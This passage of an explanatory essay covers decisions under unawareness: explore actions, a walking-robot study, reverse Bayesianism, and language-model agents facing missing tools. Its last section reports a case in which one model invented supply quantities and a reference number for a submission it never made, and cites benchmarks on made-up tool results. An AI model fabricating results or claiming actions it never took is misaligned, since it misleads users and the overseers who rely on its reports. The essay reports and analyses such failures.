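| $1/(t+1)^2$ | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% |

In the last row, an agent that searches forever still has only an even chance of finding the action. Halpern and colleagues prove that whether the agent can learn to act well depends on the sum of these probabilities, $\sum_t D(1,t)$. If the sum grows without limit, the agent can learn to do almost as well as if it had known every action from the start. If the sum is finite and no single search is certain to succeed, no method can guarantee this. How fast the sum grows determines whether learning takes a reasonable or an exponentially long time.

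An agent with a deadline also has to decide whether searching is worthwhile. Suppose it earns 1 per step with its best known action, would earn 3 with an undiscovered one, and earns nothing during a step spent searching. Each search has a 10% chance of success. With $T$ steps left, a search gives up 1 now for an expected gain of 0.2 on each of the remaining $T-1$ steps, so it is worthwhile if $0.2(T-1) > 1$, or when more than six steps remain. This assumes that there is something to find. If the agent isn't sure of that, each failed search is a further reason to stop.

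Rong, Halpern and Saxena later used this approach in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) to teach a simulated humanoid robot to walk. They gave it the number of its joints and the range of each, but no information about how to walk. The "actions" it had to discover were useful sequences of joint movements. A program that tried random sequences found no stable gait in 24 hours, and the robot never got further than 0.34 metres before falling. Another program, which repeated any useful movement it found, produced one stable gait with a speed of 0.0058 metres per second. Rong and colleagues' method found several stable gaits, the fastest at about 14 times that speed.

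The basic joint movements were on the robot's list from the beginning, so this kind of discovery is compatible with a fixed list of motor commands. But discovering a new option is different from learning whether a known option is available. The commuter can give some credence to "there is a better way to get there that I haven't thought of", but she can't choose that way before she has thought of it. She can choose to look for it, and once she has found the bicycle, she needs to add it to the options she compares.

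### Changing one's beliefs when an option appears

She also needs to fit the bicycle into her existing beliefs. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for doing this. They define a state as a full specification of what each act would lead to. Suppose the commuter knows of two acts, taking the bus and walking, and cares only whether she arrives on time. There are then four states, to which she might give these credences:

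| | Walking would get her there on time | Walking would make her late |
|---|---|---|
| The bus would get her there on time | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The bus would make her late | 0.2 | 0.1 |

When she notices the bicycle, each state splits in two, depending on whether cycling would get her there on time, so there are now eight states. If $E(s)$ is the pair of new states that replaces the old state $s$, Karni and Vierø's rule is

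$$\frac{P_{\text{old}}(s)}{P_{\text{old}}(s')} = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(E(s))}{P_{\text{new}}(E(s'))}$$

The four pairs still cover every possibility, so each keeps its old probability. The bus still has a 0.7 chance of getting her there on time and walking a 0.6 chance. But the rule doesn't determine how to divide each pair's probability. The pair with probability 0.4 could be divided into 0.35 and 0.05, or 0.05 and 0.35, and cycling could have any chance of success from 0 to 1.

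The result is different if she discovers a new *outcome*, for example that she could be robbed on the way. Two acts and three outcomes give nine states, five of which are new. If she gives the new states a total probability of 0.1, the probabilities of the old ones shrink proportionally, to 0.36, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.09. The rule is called "reverse Bayesianism" because it does the opposite of ordinary Bayesian learning, which removes possibilities and scales up the rest.

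Karni and Vierø's rule doesn't give the probability of the new states. They answer this complaint by pointing out that Bayesian theory doesn't explain where an agent's original probabilities come from either. This is a fair reply for a theory of rational belief, but the commuter needs some estimate of the probability before she can decide whether to cycle. She will have to get it from experience, perhaps from how long other people take to cycle the same distance.

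Philosophers disagree about whether the old ratios should always stay the same. If the city provides hire bicycles because its roads are congested, noticing the bicycles is evidence that the bus will be late. A defender of the rule can divide the change into two steps. The commuter first adds the bicycle as a possibility without changing the old ratios, and then updates in the ordinary way on the fact that the city provides it.

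The same rule applies to possibilities that an agent had in mind but considered impossible. Doctors in Panama once stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and didn't realise that the mosquitoes breeding there spread yellow fever. An ordinary Bayesian can never raise a probability from zero. A robot certain that X2 couldn't move its right arm could therefore never learn otherwise, even after an engineer switched the wires. Schwarz's robot avoids this by keeping some credence for surprising effects, whereas Karni and Vierø's rule lets an agent add them later.

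### Language-model agents and missing tools

Agents built on language models often use software tools, such as a search engine or a booking service. The agent writes the tool's name and the details of its request, and other software runs the tool. Unless that software restricts the agent's output, the agent can name a tool that doesn't exist. Writing text is like sending a motor command, in that the agent can always do it, even when the tool it names isn't available.

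*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) treats confidently choosing a non-existent or irrelevant tool as a distinct kind of error. It adds that a model's knowledge of tools is largely fixed in training, while providers keep changing and withdrawing them. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) introduces a test of whether agents refrain from calling a tool when none is suitable, and reports that many fail even in simple cases. It also links better reasoning to more invented tools.

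Newer models vary in how they react to a missing tool. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a task about emergency supplies in which the model lacked the tool it needed. Gemini 3 Flash called no tools. It invented quantities, including 1,200 bottles of water and 450 medical kits, and gave a reference number for a submission it had never made. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the missing tool and offered the user three ways to proceed, GPT-5.5 said that the tool was unavailable, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to continue. In another case, a model correctly reported that it had no tool for counting words but carried out the later steps anyway. These are single cases, so they don't show how often each model makes such mistakes.

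Agents also make mistakes with tools that work. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks in fields such as medicine and law. A model could fail by skipping a tool it needed, ignoring a tool's result, making up a result or using a tool unnecessarily. The best model avoided all four failures about 86% of the time. Knowing which tools are missing won't make an agent reliable if it makes these mistakes with the tools it has.

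A probability of availability is most useful when a tool on the list is sometimes out of service. Suppose an agent has to replace a customer's hotel booking with a better one, which is worth 10 more to her. If the agent cancels the old room and then can't book the new one, she will have nowhere to stay, which is worth −100. An agent that assumes the booking tool will work is indifferent about which step to take first. But if there is a 20% chance that the tool is down, cancelling first is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12, while booking first is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The agent would reach the same decision if it treated the 20% as the chance that its booking request will fail.

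Other changes need a different remedy.

| What happens | Does a probability of availability help? | Does an updated list help? |
|---|---|---|
| A tool is sometimes out of service | Yes, the agent can plan for a failed call | Only if the outage lasts a while |
| The provider withdraws a tool | Yes, but the agent may need several failed calls to learn this | Yes |
| The provider adds a tool | No, the agent has nothing to assign the probability to | Yes |
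| A tool keeps its name but works differently | No, the agent has to relearn its effects | Only if the list describes the change |
| The agent makes up a result instead of calling a tool | No | No |

When tools change often, designers could give the agent a command that fetches the current list. This would work like Halpern and colleagues' explore action, except that it would almost certainly find a new tool if there was one. The agent would still have to decide when to use the command, since fetching the list before every step would waste time.

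The model that knew it couldn't count words would have carried on even with an up-to-date list. It needed to recognise that the later steps depended on the count. The surrounding software could catch invented results by comparing the agent's report with a record of the calls the agent made. That record would have been empty in the emergency supplies case.
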